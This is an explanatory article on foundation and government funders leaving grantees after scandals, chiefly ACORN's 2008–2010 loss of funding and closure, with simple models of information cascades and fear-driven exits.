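# Funder Withdrawals After Public Controversies: ACORN and Komen–Planned Parenthood

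## How grants work and why funders leave together

A funder exit is a funder's decision to suspend, end or not renew its support for a grantee, the organization that receives the money. Exits sometimes follow a public controversy. In the United States, foundations and government agencies dropped the community-organizing group ACORN in 2008 and 2009, which then closed. When the breast-cancer charity Susan G. Komen dropped Planned Parenthood in 2012, the decision hurt Komen rather than its grantee.

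ACORN, the Association of Community Organizations for Reform Now, began in 1970 as a grassroots organization speaking for low-income families. By 2009 it had grown into a national network working on affordable housing, foreclosure counseling and voter registration. Its lawyer put the membership at 500,000, according to *ACORN* (2011), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress.

Nancy Brinker founded Komen in 1982 and named it after her sister, who had died of breast cancer at 36. Komen raises money for research, patient support and advocacy. It has also made grants to other organizations, so it is a funder that must answer to its own donors. Planned Parenthood provides sex education and reproductive health care, including abortion, and traces its history to a birth-control clinic that opened in Brooklyn in 1916.

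### Where a grantee's money comes from

A foundation grant is usually a promise of a fixed sum for a fixed period, often one to three years. The foundation has no duty to renew it, though many grantees plan on renewal because they have salaries to pay the year after. Restricted money must go to a stated purpose, while unrestricted money can go to rent, lawyers or whatever the grantee needs most. GAO's *Preliminary Observations on Funding, Oversight, and Investigations and Prosecutions of ACORN* (2010) lists typical restricted federal awards: $450,484 to the ACORN Institute for fire prevention and nearly $2 million to ACORN Associates for dealing with lead paint.

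In a crisis, this distinction affects an organization's runway, meaning how long it can keep operating on its reserves and remaining income. A group with $2 million in unrestricted reserves that spends $500,000 a month and still takes in $300,000 runs $200,000 short each month, so it can last ten months. If another funder giving $100,000 a month leaves, the runway falls to under seven months. A big restricted grant for lead removal hardly helps, since the group cannot spend it on its national office's payroll.

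Funders can suspend, cancel or decline to renew a grant, and some of these exits are much easier to see than others. A funder that suspends a grant stops paying for a while but keeps the option to resume. *Local Affiliates Seek to Rise From the Ruins* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2010) reports that the Needmor Fund, a $25 million foundation in Ohio, suspended funding to ACORN's affiliates for four months in 2008 and then resumed it. A funder can also cancel a grant, sometimes with money still unpaid. Non-renewal needs no announcement because the grant runs out, so a board may have decided on it many months before anybody outside notices.

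Government money often reaches an organization indirectly, when a grant recipient passes on part of its grant through a subgrant or subcontract. GAO counted $44.6 million in direct federal grants to ACORN or potentially related organizations in fiscal years 2005 through 2009, and at least $3.8 million in subgrants and subcontracts. The second figure is a minimum because agencies did not have to collect data on these indirect awards. Agencies also generally left oversight of them to the first recipient. An agency could therefore support a controversial group without knowing it.

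The phrase "potentially related" reflects the difficulty of establishing affiliation. An affiliate is a legally separate organization tied to a national one through its name, staff, contracts or governance, and ACORN had many. The one that received the most federal money, ACORN Housing Corporation, got more than $25 million in 2008 from NeighborWorks, a housing organization that Congress funds. To find such groups, GAO looked for organizations that shared an address, phone number, bank account, employer identification number, executive or board member with ACORN. It warned that none of these proves that one organization controls the other. In a separate opinion, GAO (2010) concluded that the housing group, by then renamed, was no longer an ACORN affiliate because the two had no current financial or organizational relationship. Several large state affiliates also tried to distance themselves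 from the national body. MPR News' *ACORN disbanding because of money woes, scandal* (2010) reported that the New York and California groups broke away in 2010 and changed their names in the hope of bringing revenue back.

Membership dues are harder for a critic to cut off than grants, because many people would each have to stop paying. ACORN made a principle of relying on dues, declaring in an undated statement in the archive of the IWW, a labor union, that its members paid for the organization. By the 2000s it also had some very large backers. The Service Employees International Union gave ACORN and its affiliates more than $4 million in 2006–07, according to Truthdig's *ACORN's Money Tree Has Many Branches*.

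A donor-advised fund is an account at a sponsoring charity, which takes legal control of the money once the donor contributes it. The donor can then only recommend grants. In testimony on abuses of these accounts, the IRS, the US tax authority, gave the example of a donor who puts in $1 million, deducts all of it that year and advises on gifts later; the sponsor must have the right to disregard the advice. These accounts are now a large part of American giving, and Uchida (2026), in *5 takeaways from the 2026 DAF Fundraising Report*, put their assets at $326.5 billion in more than three million accounts. If one sponsor refuses to fund a grantee, it can stop gifts from many donors who still support that grantee.

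### Why exits cluster

A defunding cascade is a series of funder exits close together in time, whatever the cause. The simplest cause is a common shock, in which all the funders learn the same news and each decides independently to leave. For example, if twenty foundations each refuse to fund groups with false accounts, all twenty will leave when they learn of an embezzlement, and each would have left even if it were the only funder.

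Exit contagion occurs when one funder's exit makes another's more likely than the facts alone would. It can work through information or fear.

In an information cascade, people follow earlier choices and disregard their own evidence. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that fully rational people can do this. One of its examples is a journal referee who learns that other journals have already rejected the paper. A later survey, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), updates the theory. An earlier version of the survey cites patients who refuse good kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue refused them, and employers who take a gap in an applicant's résumé as a sign that other employers said no. A grantee that has just lost a big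 grant is in much the same position as that applicant.

To apply the model to grants, suppose that funders decide one after another whether to leave, and that each initially sees a 50% chance that the grantee is badly run. Each has one piece of private evidence, perhaps from a site visit or a call to a former employee, that is right two-thirds of the time. Funders see what earlier funders did but not what they knew. If everything else balances out, a funder follows its own evidence.

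The first funder has unfavorable evidence, puts the chance of bad management at two thirds, and leaves. The second can infer what the first must have known. Had its own evidence been favorable, the two pieces would have canceled out and it would have stayed. It leaves, so its evidence was unfavorable too. Now comes a third funder, with favorable evidence. Each unfavorable piece doubles the odds of bad management and each favorable piece halves them:

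1 × 2 × 2 × ½ = 2

The odds are two to one, a probability of two thirds, so the third funder leaves despite its own evidence. The fourth learns nothing from that exit, because the third would have left whatever it knew. The fourth therefore makes the same calculation and also leaves, as does every funder after it.

For a sound grantee, the chance that the first two funders both hold mistaken evidence is ⅓ × ⅓, or one in nine. A mistaken run can also begin later, after early funders have split evenly. If *p* is the accuracy of the evidence (⅔ here), Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate the chance of ending in the correct cascade as *p*²/(*p*² + (1 − *p*)²), or four fifths. So one sound grantee in five eventually loses all its later funders by mistake. These figures use the survey's rule for ties. In the 1992 version, an undecided funder tosses a coin, which doubles the chance that the first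 two funders both leave by mistake to two in nine.

Following the others is still sensible for each funder, since one that relied only on its own evidence would be wrong a third of the time. But the later funders never reveal what they know, so that information is wasted. If nine funders shared their evidence and went with the majority, they would be wrong about one time in seven, and a larger group would be wrong less often.

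One well-informed funder can have the same effect as two ordinary ones. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that when the person with the best evidence moves first, everyone else follows. Suppose a large foundation has audited the grantee and is right four times in five. Its exit makes the odds of bad management four to one. A second funder with favorable evidence would still put the odds at two to one, so it would leave too.

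The model's assumption of even odds matters a lot. If funders begin by thinking there is a one-in-ten chance of bad management, a single piece of unfavorable evidence raises it to two in eleven, and the first funder stays. So does every funder after it, ignoring whatever bad evidence they have. This is also an information cascade, but one in which funders stay. It probably takes a public scandal to bring a trusted grantee's odds close enough to even for a cascade of exits to start, so a common shock and an information cascade can be parts of the same episode. The model also assumes that each funder's evidence is independent. In a scandal, funders largely read the same newspapers, and three exits over one article are only slightly stronger evidence than one exit. Foundation staff can also talk to each other, and an exit conveys more when the funder explains it.

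A funder may leave because it fears being the last one publicly tied to the grantee, even if it has no doubts about the grantee itself. If critics have a fixed amount of attention and divide it equally among ten funders, one departure raises each remaining funder's share from a tenth to a ninth. A funder that could tolerate a tenth but not a ninth then leaves, which raises the share to an eighth. This can continue until all ten have left, even if none has changed its opinion of the grantee's work. In September 2009 The Christian Science Monitor's *ACORN scandal* noted that foundations and individual donors might cut their funding if ACORN's image did not recover. A funder with that worry cares about an investigator's findings mainly because of how they affect the publicity.

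One funder's withdrawal can also push others to leave for financial reasons. Each withdrawal shortens the time before the organization runs out of money, and a grant to an organization that is about to close accomplishes very little. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention bank runs, and creditors who refuse to renegotiate a debt after another creditor has refused. They acknowledge that in both cases the first to act directly affect what the others stand to lose, as well as what the others believe.

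The three main explanations lead to different expectations:

| | Common shock | Information cascade | Fear of being last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Exits bunch after each piece of news, in no particular order | Exits follow other exits, especially those of well-informed funders, without fresh news | Exits speed up as fewer funders remain, or after critics name those that do |
| Stated reasons | The grantee's conduct | Other funders' judgment, or general doubts with little evidence behind them | Publicity and distraction, or no reason; private praise may continue |
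| After exoneration | Funders return if the findings answer the charge that made them leave | Modest public good news can bring many back quickly | Few want to be first back; quiet or indirect support returns earlier |

Timing is the easiest of these to observe and also the easiest to misread. Foundation boards meet on different schedules, so funders reacting separately to the same September news can leave in September, November and January and seem to be following one another. Stated reasons are also weak evidence, because hardly any funder will announce that it was afraid or that it copied another. The Chronicle of Philanthropy found in 2010 that some of the national foundations that had left ACORN were not eager to discuss it, which is consistent with either fear or ordinary institutional caution.

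Which funders return is probably the best way to tell the two kinds of contagion apart. In the worked example, a cascade rests on two pieces of evidence, however many funders have left. One favorable public report, no more reliable than a single funder's own evidence, is enough to bring a funder with favorable evidence back to even odds. That funder then follows its own evidence and stays or returns. Bikhchandani and colleagues observe that conformity resting on punishment instead grows sturdier the longer it lasts. The test works only if exoneration arrives while the grantee still exists.

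### The cost of staying and the cost of leaving

The cost of staying is the money, reputation, attention or political goodwill that a funder loses by keeping a controversial grantee. The cost of leaving is what it loses by dropping the grantee, including its own donors, staff and standing. These are separate quantities, and a funder can face a high cost both ways. Call them *S* and *L*, and let *V* be the value the funder sees in the grant over the next best use of the money. Leaving is the better choice when

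*S* > *V* + *L*

Bad news about the grantee's management lowers *V*, and so does an information cascade, in which funders take other funders' choices as evidence about the grantee. Fear of being last affects *S*. A funder that has never dropped a controversial grantee can easily overlook *L* because it has little idea how large *L* is.

The risk a funder takes by leaving depends largely on where its own money comes from. A foundation that lives on its endowment has no donors to lose, so it mainly risks criticism. Pablo Eisenberg of Georgetown University, for example, called the foundations that abandoned ACORN "cowardly". Komen had to raise money from the public, so its exit could anger the people who funded its grants. A funder also faces less criticism when it leaves at the same time as others, because the criticism is spread among them.

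## ACORN in 2008: a concealed embezzlement and the first withdrawals

Wade Rathke founded ACORN and led it for its first 38 years. Its living-wage campaigns raised pay for low-income workers in several states and, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, led to the 2007 increase in the federal minimum wage. ACORN also fought banks over predatory lending, or lending on abusive terms. It estimated that it registered more than two million voters between 2003 and 2008.

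Estimates of ACORN's membership vary, and all appear to come from ACORN itself. The Chronicle put the peak at more than 400,000. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit used 500,000 in *Acorn v. United States* (2010), as did ACORN's lawyer. The nonprofit commentator Rick Cohen gave a figure of 400,000 member families in *ACORN's Dilemma and Ours* (2008), which may explain some of the gap, since a family can include several members.

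### How money moved through the network

ACORN was a nonprofit corporation without tax-exempt status, and charitable money reached it through affiliates that had that status. Republican staff traced some of these payments for Senator Charles Grassley in the Senate Finance Committee's *Review of ACORN Tax-exempt Status* (2009). They found that Project Vote, a voter-registration charity, received about $8.7 million in gifts and grants in 2006. It paid $4.6 million to ACORN and nearly $800,000 to Citizens Consulting, which kept the network's books. Another charity, the American Institute for Social Justice, made $6.7 million in grants, almost all of them to ACORN and its affiliates. The institute received $846,817 from ACORN Housing Corporation, so money that a donor gave for housing could pass through two charities and end up at ACORN.

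The staff, who worked for ACORN's political opponents, suspected that these transfers paid for lobbying and political work that charities are not allowed to fund. But they conceded that charities can pay for nonpartisan voter registration, and they were unsure whether the IRS could tax payments to a contractor as political spending.

They linked 94 organizations to ACORN. Of these, 42 were tax-exempt, and 31 of those 42 gave the same New Orleans address. The Second Circuit cited an estimate of about 200 entities at one point and an internal count of 29 in 2008. Whichever count is right, a foundation could confirm that its grantee had done the promised work and still know little about who controlled the grantee or where its payments went next.

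Wade Rathke held much of the control over ACORN. Pablo Eisenberg interviewed more than a dozen insiders for *After an Embezzlement, an Advocacy Group Seeks to Regain Trust* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2008) and found that the bylaws let Rathke appoint the head organizers of local and state affiliates. Insiders said that when the Los Angeles board chose Amy Schur, he refused to accept her. She left, and the director of the Illinois affiliate then took that affiliate out of the network. Rathke denied blocking Schur's appointment. Senior organizers also told Eisenberg that Rathke kept all other staff from having access to ACORN's board.

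### The embezzlement

Rathke's brother Dale ran Citizens Consulting. He took $948,607.50 in 1999 and 2000, according to Cohen. The Spokesman-Review's *Ex-ACORN officer embezzled* reports that ACORN's documents showed he spent it on luxury hotels and trips on the Concorde.

Wade Rathke learned of the theft from an employee. ACORN's executives agreed privately that the Rathke family would repay $30,000 a year from 2001 in exchange for confidentiality, and they did not go to the police. At that rate, full repayment would have taken almost 32 years. Citizens Consulting recorded the missing money as a loan, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Money Misappropriated at Two Charities* (2008).

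Rathke then told the management council, ten senior organizers who advised him. Several members said they agreed to keep quiet because he promised to consult an outside lawyer and get approval from the board's executive committee. They later concluded that he had done neither, though he maintained that he had asked a lawyer. Almost no one on the board knew. Dale Rathke left Citizens Consulting in 2001 but stayed at headquarters until 2008 as his brother's assistant, earning $38,000 a year.

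ACORN's president, Maude Hurd, defended the secrecy as a way to protect the organization and recover the money. Wade Rathke believed disclosure would have put ACORN out of business. He may have been right about the danger in 2000, but the secrecy made the eventual disclosure much worse. Funders in 2008 had to consider both the theft and its concealment for eight years by senior staff, many of whom were still in their jobs.

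The Second Circuit credited a whistleblower with revealing the embezzlement, while The Spokesman-Review wrote that a donor revealed it. Eisenberg reported that about 150 ACORN organizers were furious when they heard the news at a meeting in May 2008. ACORN disclosed the theft on June 2. Dale Rathke lost his job, and Wade Rathke resigned as chief organizer that month but kept his post at ACORN International, a related organization. Bertha Lewis, who ran the New York affiliate, became interim chief organizer.

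The family had repaid only $210,000. Drummond Pike, a friend of Wade Rathke, anonymously provided the remaining $738,000. Pike was the founder and chief executive of the Tides Foundation, which passed money to progressive nonprofits, including some ACORN affiliates. The New York Times identified him from ACORN emails in August, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundation Leader Covers Charity's Debt* (2008), though he would not confirm or deny it to the newspaper.

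ACORN also asked its lawyer, Elizabeth Kingsley, to review the whole network. In her memo of June 19, quoted in The American Spectator's *ACORN's Prophetic Lawyer*, she warned the leaders that if they did not make hard choices, others would almost certainly make them instead. That October, The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Acorn Study Reveals Potential Problems* (2008) reported that she had questioned the use of charitable donations for political work, the transfers between affiliates and the employment of one person at several affiliates. Kingsley, who was sympathetic to ACORN, raised several of these concerns more than a year before Grassley's staff did.

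ACORN hired two law firms to examine the embezzlement and the organization's corporate structure, and an accounting firm to propose better financial controls. But when two of the board's 51 members sued for access to financial records, the rest voted to withdraw the suit, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Acorn Board Votes to Drop Lawsuit*.

### Three funders respond to the same news

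The Catholic Campaign for Human Development, the US bishops' anti-poverty program, suspended all its grants to 40 local ACORN affiliates within weeks of the disclosure. It had just approved the grants, which totaled $1.13 million, for a funding year starting on July 1. Sadowski reported in *CCHD ends funding to ACORN over financial irregularities* that the campaign had given more than $7.3 million to over 320 ACORN projects in ten years.

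Its chairman, Bishop Roger Morin, wrote to more than 200 bishops on July 11 about an investigation by forensic accountants. The bishops feared that partisan or fraudulent use of their grants could threaten the church's tax exemption, according to The Washington Times (2008).

The Needmor Fund, which gave about $150,000 a year to local ACORN affiliates, suspended its grants for four months beginning in June, and its executive committee voted in September to resume them. Its director, Dave Beckwith, told The Washington Post that ACORN had taken corrective action (report excerpted in Common Sense Times, *Embattled ACORN Losing Private Funding*, 2009). Eisenberg expected many other donors to resume their funding too.

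The Ford Foundation, which had given nearly $2 million, suspended support for ACORN and its affiliates in about the autumn of 2008. Its spokeswoman cited inadequate financial controls, according to the same Post report, as quoted in Hot Air's *ACORN now losing private foundation grants* (2009). Needmor considered it enough that ACORN had replaced its leader and hired outside reviewers. Ford could see the same changes but evidently found them insufficient.

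These early decisions look more like responses to the same shock than exit contagion. The Catholic program and Needmor both acted in June, before the national press reported the theft in July, and both cited the embezzlement. There is no public sign that either copied the other. Ford withdrew later, and its decision is harder to interpret, but its stated reason also concerned ACORN's finances.

### The voter-registration accusations

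In October 2008, a month before the presidential election, ACORN's voter registration drive became national news. About 13,000 canvassers had helped collect 1.3 million registrations, and some had submitted duplicate forms or forms with invented names. Some registrants told election officials that canvassers, who said they would lose their jobs if they missed a daily quota, had asked them to fill out several cards. ACORN's spokesman said the bad forms were a tiny fraction of the total and that ACORN had discovered many of them itself. Project Vote later estimated that officials rejected about 400,000 forms, most of them duplicates, and that only a few percent were fraudulent.

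A false registration form leads to a false vote only if somebody uses it to cast one. Much of the campaign rhetoric ignored that distinction. In a debate on October 15, the Republican candidate, John McCain, said ACORN might be about to commit "one of the greatest frauds in voter history."

*Manipulating the Public Agenda* (Dreier and Martin, 2009) is the most detailed study of the coverage. Dreier and Martin collected all 647 stories about ACORN that 15 news organizations ran in 2007 and 2008. The organizations were four national newspapers, eight broadcasters and three local newspapers in cities where ACORN had long worked. They classified each story by its frame, or its interpretation of events, and checked whether stories that alleged voter fraud included certain relevant facts.

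More than 60% of the stories, at least 389, appeared in October 2008. Voter fraud was the frame in 55% of all the stories and in 76% of those from October. Of the stories alleging voter fraud, 82.8% did not mention that actual voter fraud is very rare, and 80.3% did not mention that ACORN was reporting irregular forms to the authorities, as the law required. Almost half of the October stories linked ACORN to Barack Obama, the Democratic candidate. Local papers, which were more likely to check with county election boards, used the fraud frame less often.

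Dreier and Martin argue that business groups and conservative commentators had developed these accusations since 2006, that the McCain campaign adopted them and that the mainstream press repeated them without checking. The story counts are good evidence of a sudden surge. The figures on omissions are more debatable because they depend on Dreier and Martin's view of what a fair story should include, and a short news item could fail several of these tests without containing any false statements. Dreier was also not a neutral observer. Steins (2008) noted in *A Scandal At The Nation's Largest Community Organizing Group?* that he had already co-written a piece that July putting the embezzlement in "the larger context."

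The study did not examine funders, so it cannot show whether the coverage drove any of them away. But Dreier and Martin cite an October survey in which 82% of respondents had heard of ACORN. A foundation that had supported a little-known local group in 2007 was now associated with a national controversy.

### The Catholic program makes its exit permanent

The Catholic program's grants were still on hold when the accusations became public, and Morin then tightened the conditions for resuming them. In a mid-October letter, which the Archdiocese of Baltimore published in part, he said the suspension would last until it was clear the money would not go to an organization that had engaged in unlawful activities or registration fraud. This applied even if no church money had paid for the misconduct.

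The program's subcommittee met on November 8 and 9 and voted unanimously to end the funding. The US Conference of Catholic Bishops cited ACORN's lack of financial transparency, its organizational performance, and questions about political partisanship. Morin told the bishops on November 11 that the original cutoff had nothing to do with voter registration, and the dates support his account. But the list of reasons suggests that the election controversy contributed to the permanent decision.

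By then, the auditors had found so far that the stolen money did not include the program's funds, and Morin said its local grants had reached their intended recipients, according to the Archdiocese of Baltimore's *CCHD had cut funds to ACORN before campaign*. He still ended the relationship because, he said, ACORN was too complex for the program to be confident of vetting every affiliate. At a press conference covered by Catholic News Agency (2008), he said the audit had examined finances, not activities. He could not say whether the program had ever funded the particular affiliates accused of fraud.

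The program also had more to lose than Needmor by staying with ACORN, because it depended on an annual parish collection, due on November 22 and 23. In a column reproduced in Te Deum's *Catholic Campaign for Human Development and ACORN discussed at USCCB General Assembly* (2008), Father Richard John Neuhaus, a longtime critic, suggested that Catholics return their envelopes empty. The same blog relayed a broadcaster's remark that some parishioners were putting paper acorns in theirs. These are opponents' accounts and do not prove that the subcommittee acted to protect the collection, but staying was becoming riskier just as it had to decide.

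### Exits with unclear reasons

The Annie E. Casey Foundation, which had given ACORN an average of $270,000 a year, stopped in early 2009. It said it had seen good results and believed ACORN had used the money appropriately. *Scandals Prompt Foundations to Withdraw Money From Acorn* (2009), published that autumn in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, attributed the exit to the scandals. The foundation objected, and the editors added a correction. A foundation could give the same praise whether it left because it feared publicity, because the grant had run its course, or because the recession had reduced its budget.

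JP Morgan Chase's exit is also ambiguous. The bank had given ACORN's housing affiliate more than $5 million over five years, under a commitment that ended in 2008. In 2009, after undercover videos had set off ACORN's final crisis, a spokeswoman told the Washington Examiner, for *ACORN's corporate donors backing off*, that the bank would consider no further grants. She spoke after the grant had expired, so the bank may not have ruled out a renewal at the time it ended.

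The Marguerite Casey and Charles Stewart Mott foundations also withdrew their support sometime in the year and a half before October 2009, citing concerns about fiscal responsibility and management structure. The published accounts do not show whether they withdrew before or after the videos.

### ACORN's condition by August 2009

ACORN's deputy director of national operations, Brian Kettenring, put its annual budget at $25 million, about a tenth of it from federal grants. The Catholic program, the Annie E. Casey Foundation and JP Morgan Chase had together been giving roughly $2.4 million a year, or almost another tenth. This comparison is rough because the budget figure may not cover all the affiliates that received the money. It also leaves out Ford, whose annual giving does not appear in these accounts.

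Emergency money covered part of the gap. In 2008, after donations had fallen and ACORN owed taxes, the real-estate developer Forest City Ratner quietly provided a $1 million loan and a $500,000 grant. Atlantic Yards Report (2008), a blog critical of the developer, pointed out that ACORN had an agreement to publicly support the developer's $4 billion project in Brooklyn. The loan, the grant and Pike's $738,000 came to about $2.2 million, close to one year of the known losses. But the money was not recurring, and ACORN had to repay the loan.

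By early October 2008, ACORN already had significant debts, had closed several offices, and had laid off staff. A year later it had closed 40% of its centers, which would leave about 63 of the 105 it had at its peak in 2007. Kettenring mainly blamed the recession, while former members said the scandals had also done damage, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Acorn Scales Back Operations Amid Recession and Scandals* (2009). Both explanations are plausible, and the available figures don't show how much each contributed. The closure figure dates from September 2009, so it may include a few closures that followed the videos.

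John Atlas, who wrote a history of ACORN, believed it would have recovered if the videos had never appeared. Its new financial controls and governance rules were beginning to take effect in 2009, and such changes had persuaded at least one funder, Needmor, to return. But ACORN was trying to rebuild with fewer offices and less dependable income, and most Americans now knew its name from accusations of fraud.

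## ACORN in 2009 and 2010: the undercover videos, the loss of funders and the closure

In July and August 2009, two conservative activists, James O'Keefe and Hannah Giles, carried hidden cameras into ACORN offices in eight cities. Giles dressed as a prostitute, and O'Keefe said he was her boyfriend. They asked for advice on running a brothel, avoiding taxes and escaping detection, and they told some employees that they planned to bring in underage girls from El Salvador. The project cost them about $1,300.

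Some low-level employees went along with it. One suggested that Giles lie about her work to get help buying a house for the brothel, according to the National Press Club's *ACORN Leader Concedes Scandal, Vows Reform, New Successes*. The publisher Andrew Breitbart used the recordings to launch his website BigGovernment. Between September 10 and 17 he released videos from Baltimore, Washington, Brooklyn, San Bernardino and San Diego, so funders faced a new one every day or two. A Philadelphia video followed on October 21. Investigators later found that the filmmakers had heavily edited the videos and that the employees had committed no crimes, but by then many funders had left.

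ACORN fired the employees who appeared in the videos. On September 16 it stopped admitting new clients to its service programs and began an outside review under Scott Harshbarger, a former Massachusetts attorney general who worked at the law firm Proskauer Rose. A week later it sued the filmmakers in Baltimore but eventually let the suit lapse. Bertha Lewis, by then ACORN's chief executive, apologized but also counterattacked. She promised action but warned of "modern-day McCarthyism," according to Democracy Now!'s *ACORN Head Bertha Lewis Vows Action on Employee Misconduct*. On October 6 she told the National Press Club that the employees' actions were "indefensible."

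The review grew out of a reform effort already under way. In August, before the first video, ACORN had set up an advisory committee of funders and public figures. The committee pushed the board to hire Harshbarger, according to Moberg's *After Right-Wing Attacks, SEIU Cuts Old ACORN Ties*. Proskauer (2009) wrote that many people saw the videos as a "third strike," after the embezzlement and the voter-registration accusations. Most funders still with ACORN that September had stayed through the two earlier controversies.

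### The government withdraws

Federal bodies acted within days. The dates of the funding ban and the orders that followed come mainly from *Association of Community Organizations for Reform Now v. United States*, written by Gershon (2010), the judge who first heard ACORN's challenge.

| Date in 2009 | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 10 | Breitbart releases the first video |
| September 11 | The Census Bureau ends its partnership with ACORN for the 2010 census |
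| September 14 | The Senate votes 83 to 7 to exclude ACORN from federal housing and transportation money |
| September 17 | The House votes 345 to 75 to end ACORN's federal funding |
| September 23 | The IRS removes ACORN from its volunteer tax-assistance program |
| October 1 | A government-wide ban on funding ACORN takes effect |
| Early October | FEMA, the federal disaster agency, suspends a fire-safety grant |
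| October 7 | The White House budget office tells agencies how to apply the ban |
| November 19 | The housing department, HUD, gives notice that it is suspending several contracts with the ACORN Institute |

The Census Bureau and the IRS cut ties with ACORN because of its negative publicity, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit. They were avoiding the harm that continued association could do them. All the September decisions followed the same videos and came too close together to show whether one body was copying another.

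The October exits are more informative. On September 25, FEMA told the ACORN Institute, a charity that subcontracted much of its work to ACORN, that it had won a new fire-safety grant. Five videos were public by then, and both houses of Congress had voted. FEMA suspended the grant in early October, after the ban took effect and before the institute could draw any money. This account comes from ACORN's *Complaint for Injunctive and Declaratory Relief* (2009), which put FEMA's support for past and future work at slightly under $1 million. FEMA may have chosen the winners before September 10 and sent out the letters on schedule. Even so, it did not stop the award in response to the videos, but suspended it because of the ban.

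The ban covered ACORN and "any of its affiliates, subsidiaries, or allied organizations," without defining those terms. The budget office told agencies to make sure their grantees and contractors passed no federal money to ACORN, and recommended notifying all those grantees and contractors of the ban. Gershon estimated that hundreds of organizations, if not thousands, were notified. One was a contractor in Washington State that had been satisfied with the ACORN Institute's work informing poor people about food stamps. It had planned to renew a subcontract of about $90,000 but canceled it, and the institute laid off the employees who would have done the work.

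NeighborWorks also left ACORN's housing affiliate off a list of 122 groups that shared $44 million for foreclosure counseling. The affiliate had been the fourth-largest recipient the year before. A NeighborWorks spokesman said it had "withheld a decision" while it worked out what the moves in Congress, another funder, meant, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Cohen (2009) quoted.

Several states also suspended their funding. Some of New York's funding was federal money that the state's housing finance agency received from HUD and passed on to ACORN's New York housing company. By June 2010, at least one state had restored its funding to that company.

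### Which private funders left after the videos

In early October 2009, during the video scandal, The Washington Post reported that five private funders had stopped supporting ACORN and its affiliates "over the past year and a half": Ford, Annie E. Casey, Charles Stewart Mott, Marguerite Casey and Bank of America. That period began in about April 2008, before ACORN had disclosed the embezzlement. At least two of the five, Annie E. Casey and Ford, had left before any of the videos came out, although the timing of the report made the withdrawals look like a sudden rush.

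Ford's spokeswoman said it suspended grants around the autumn of 2008, but The Chronicle of Philanthropy, summarizing a National Public Radio report, listed Ford among funders that suspended grants "in the wake of" the videos. Both accounts could be true if Ford stopped making new grants in 2008 and halted an existing one in 2009. Otherwise, the spokeswoman's date is probably more reliable because it is more specific.

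The reasons Mott and Marguerite Casey gave do not show whether they left before or after September 10. The embezzlement had already raised concerns about finances and management, but a foundation that left because of the videos could also have cited those concerns.

Bank of America probably broke with ACORN after the videos. Hoag (2009), in *ACORN Activists Refuse to Buckle to Video Scandal*, counted the break as part of the fallout. ACORN also told the court that Bank of America, Citibank and Chase had suspended or withdrawn support for its New York housing company, and told it what reasons the banks had given.

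The banks withdrew partly because the housing company no longer had a "pipeline" of borrowers to send them. They had offered mortgages and other financing to clients whom ACORN counseled, but the housing company stopped taking on new clients when federal money stopped. The banks also said they feared that working with an organization "affiliated" or "allied" with ACORN could exclude them from federally financed programs.

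This is the most direct evidence of exit contagion in the ACORN episode. Congress's vote removed the clients the banks wanted and created a legal risk for anyone who stayed. Neither reason depends on a bank changing its opinion of ACORN, whereas in an information cascade the banks would have treated the vote as evidence about how ACORN was run. But the evidence is secondhand, and ACORN had a reason to blame the ban for its losses, because it was asking a court to strike the ban down. Chase's grant commitment had also expired the year before. ACORN told the court that foundations had also left for fear of being "tainted," but it did not name any.

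The Service Employees International Union is the best-documented case of a private funder withdrawing after the videos. At a congressional hearing on September 30, Republican representative Patrick McHenry unexpectedly asked the union's secretary-treasurer, Anna Burger, about ACORN, and she replied that the union had cut all ties. A union spokeswoman then told Moberg that the union had suspended its funding of ACORN and its work with the group, and would reconsider after Harshbarger reported. Any other funder following the union's example would have heard of a complete break, although the union had only suspended its support.

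The union also knew more about ACORN than most funders did, because its president, Andy Stern, sat on the advisory committee. The union's payments to ACORN had already dropped from $1.59 million in 2008 to $245,000 in about the first nine months of 2009. Some of that decline may reflect the end of the 2008 election, but most of the union's funding had stopped before the videos appeared.

Other funders, including Needmor, stayed. Brian Kettenring of ACORN said that all its funders were concerned but that some were continuing or even increasing their support. A Washington group, the Collaborative for Education Organizing, kept the terms of a $50,000 grant it had awarded that summer, according to the Post report excerpted by Atlantic Yards Report. National Public Radio reported on October 3 that the California Endowment was about to approve a new $500,000 grant. These funders mainly supported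 particular local work, which they could more easily judge for themselves, and they were less exposed to the national controversy.

### How much money ACORN lost

About $2.5 million of ACORN's $25 million annual budget came from the federal government. Accounts differ on where the rest came from. Kettenring told the Post that it came from foundations, membership dues and private donations, but the published excerpts give no breakdown. Hoag reported for the Associated Press that most of the budget came from ACORN's 500,000 members, who were asked for $10 a month but did not all pay regularly.

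If every member had paid in full, dues would have brought in $60 million a year, more than twice the budget, so only a minority can have been doing so. The table shows what different levels of dues would imply. The first two rows are the lower and upper limits of Hoag's version, and the third is an assumption to illustrate ACORN relying mainly on institutions.

| Share of the budget from dues | Annual dues | Members paying $10 every month | Left for foundations, unions, banks and other donors |
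|---|---|---|---|
| Half | $12.5 million | About 104,000 | $10 million |
| Everything except federal money | $22.5 million | 187,500 | Nothing |
| One tenth | $2.5 million | About 21,000 | $20 million |

In April 2010, Lewis said that ACORN's annual budget had fallen from $25 million to $4 million and its staff from between 350 and 600 people to four. By Hoag's account, ACORN would have kept at least half its income even if it had lost all its funding from government agencies, foundations, unions and banks. Even if all of the remaining $4 million was dues, dues must have fallen by more than two thirds from the $12.5 million in the first row.

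That could have happened without members turning against ACORN. By April several state affiliates had left the network, presumably taking many dues-paying members with them, and ACORN had lost most of the staff who kept in touch with the rest. Still, the collapse is easier to explain if institutions provided most of the money. In the third row, their withdrawal alone would account for nearly all of the collapse.

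The departing funders whose annual contributions are known had given about $6.5 million a year, far less than the full $21 million. The Catholic program, Annie E. Casey and Chase together gave about $2.4 million of that, the Service Employees gave $1.59 million, and the federal government gave $2.5 million.

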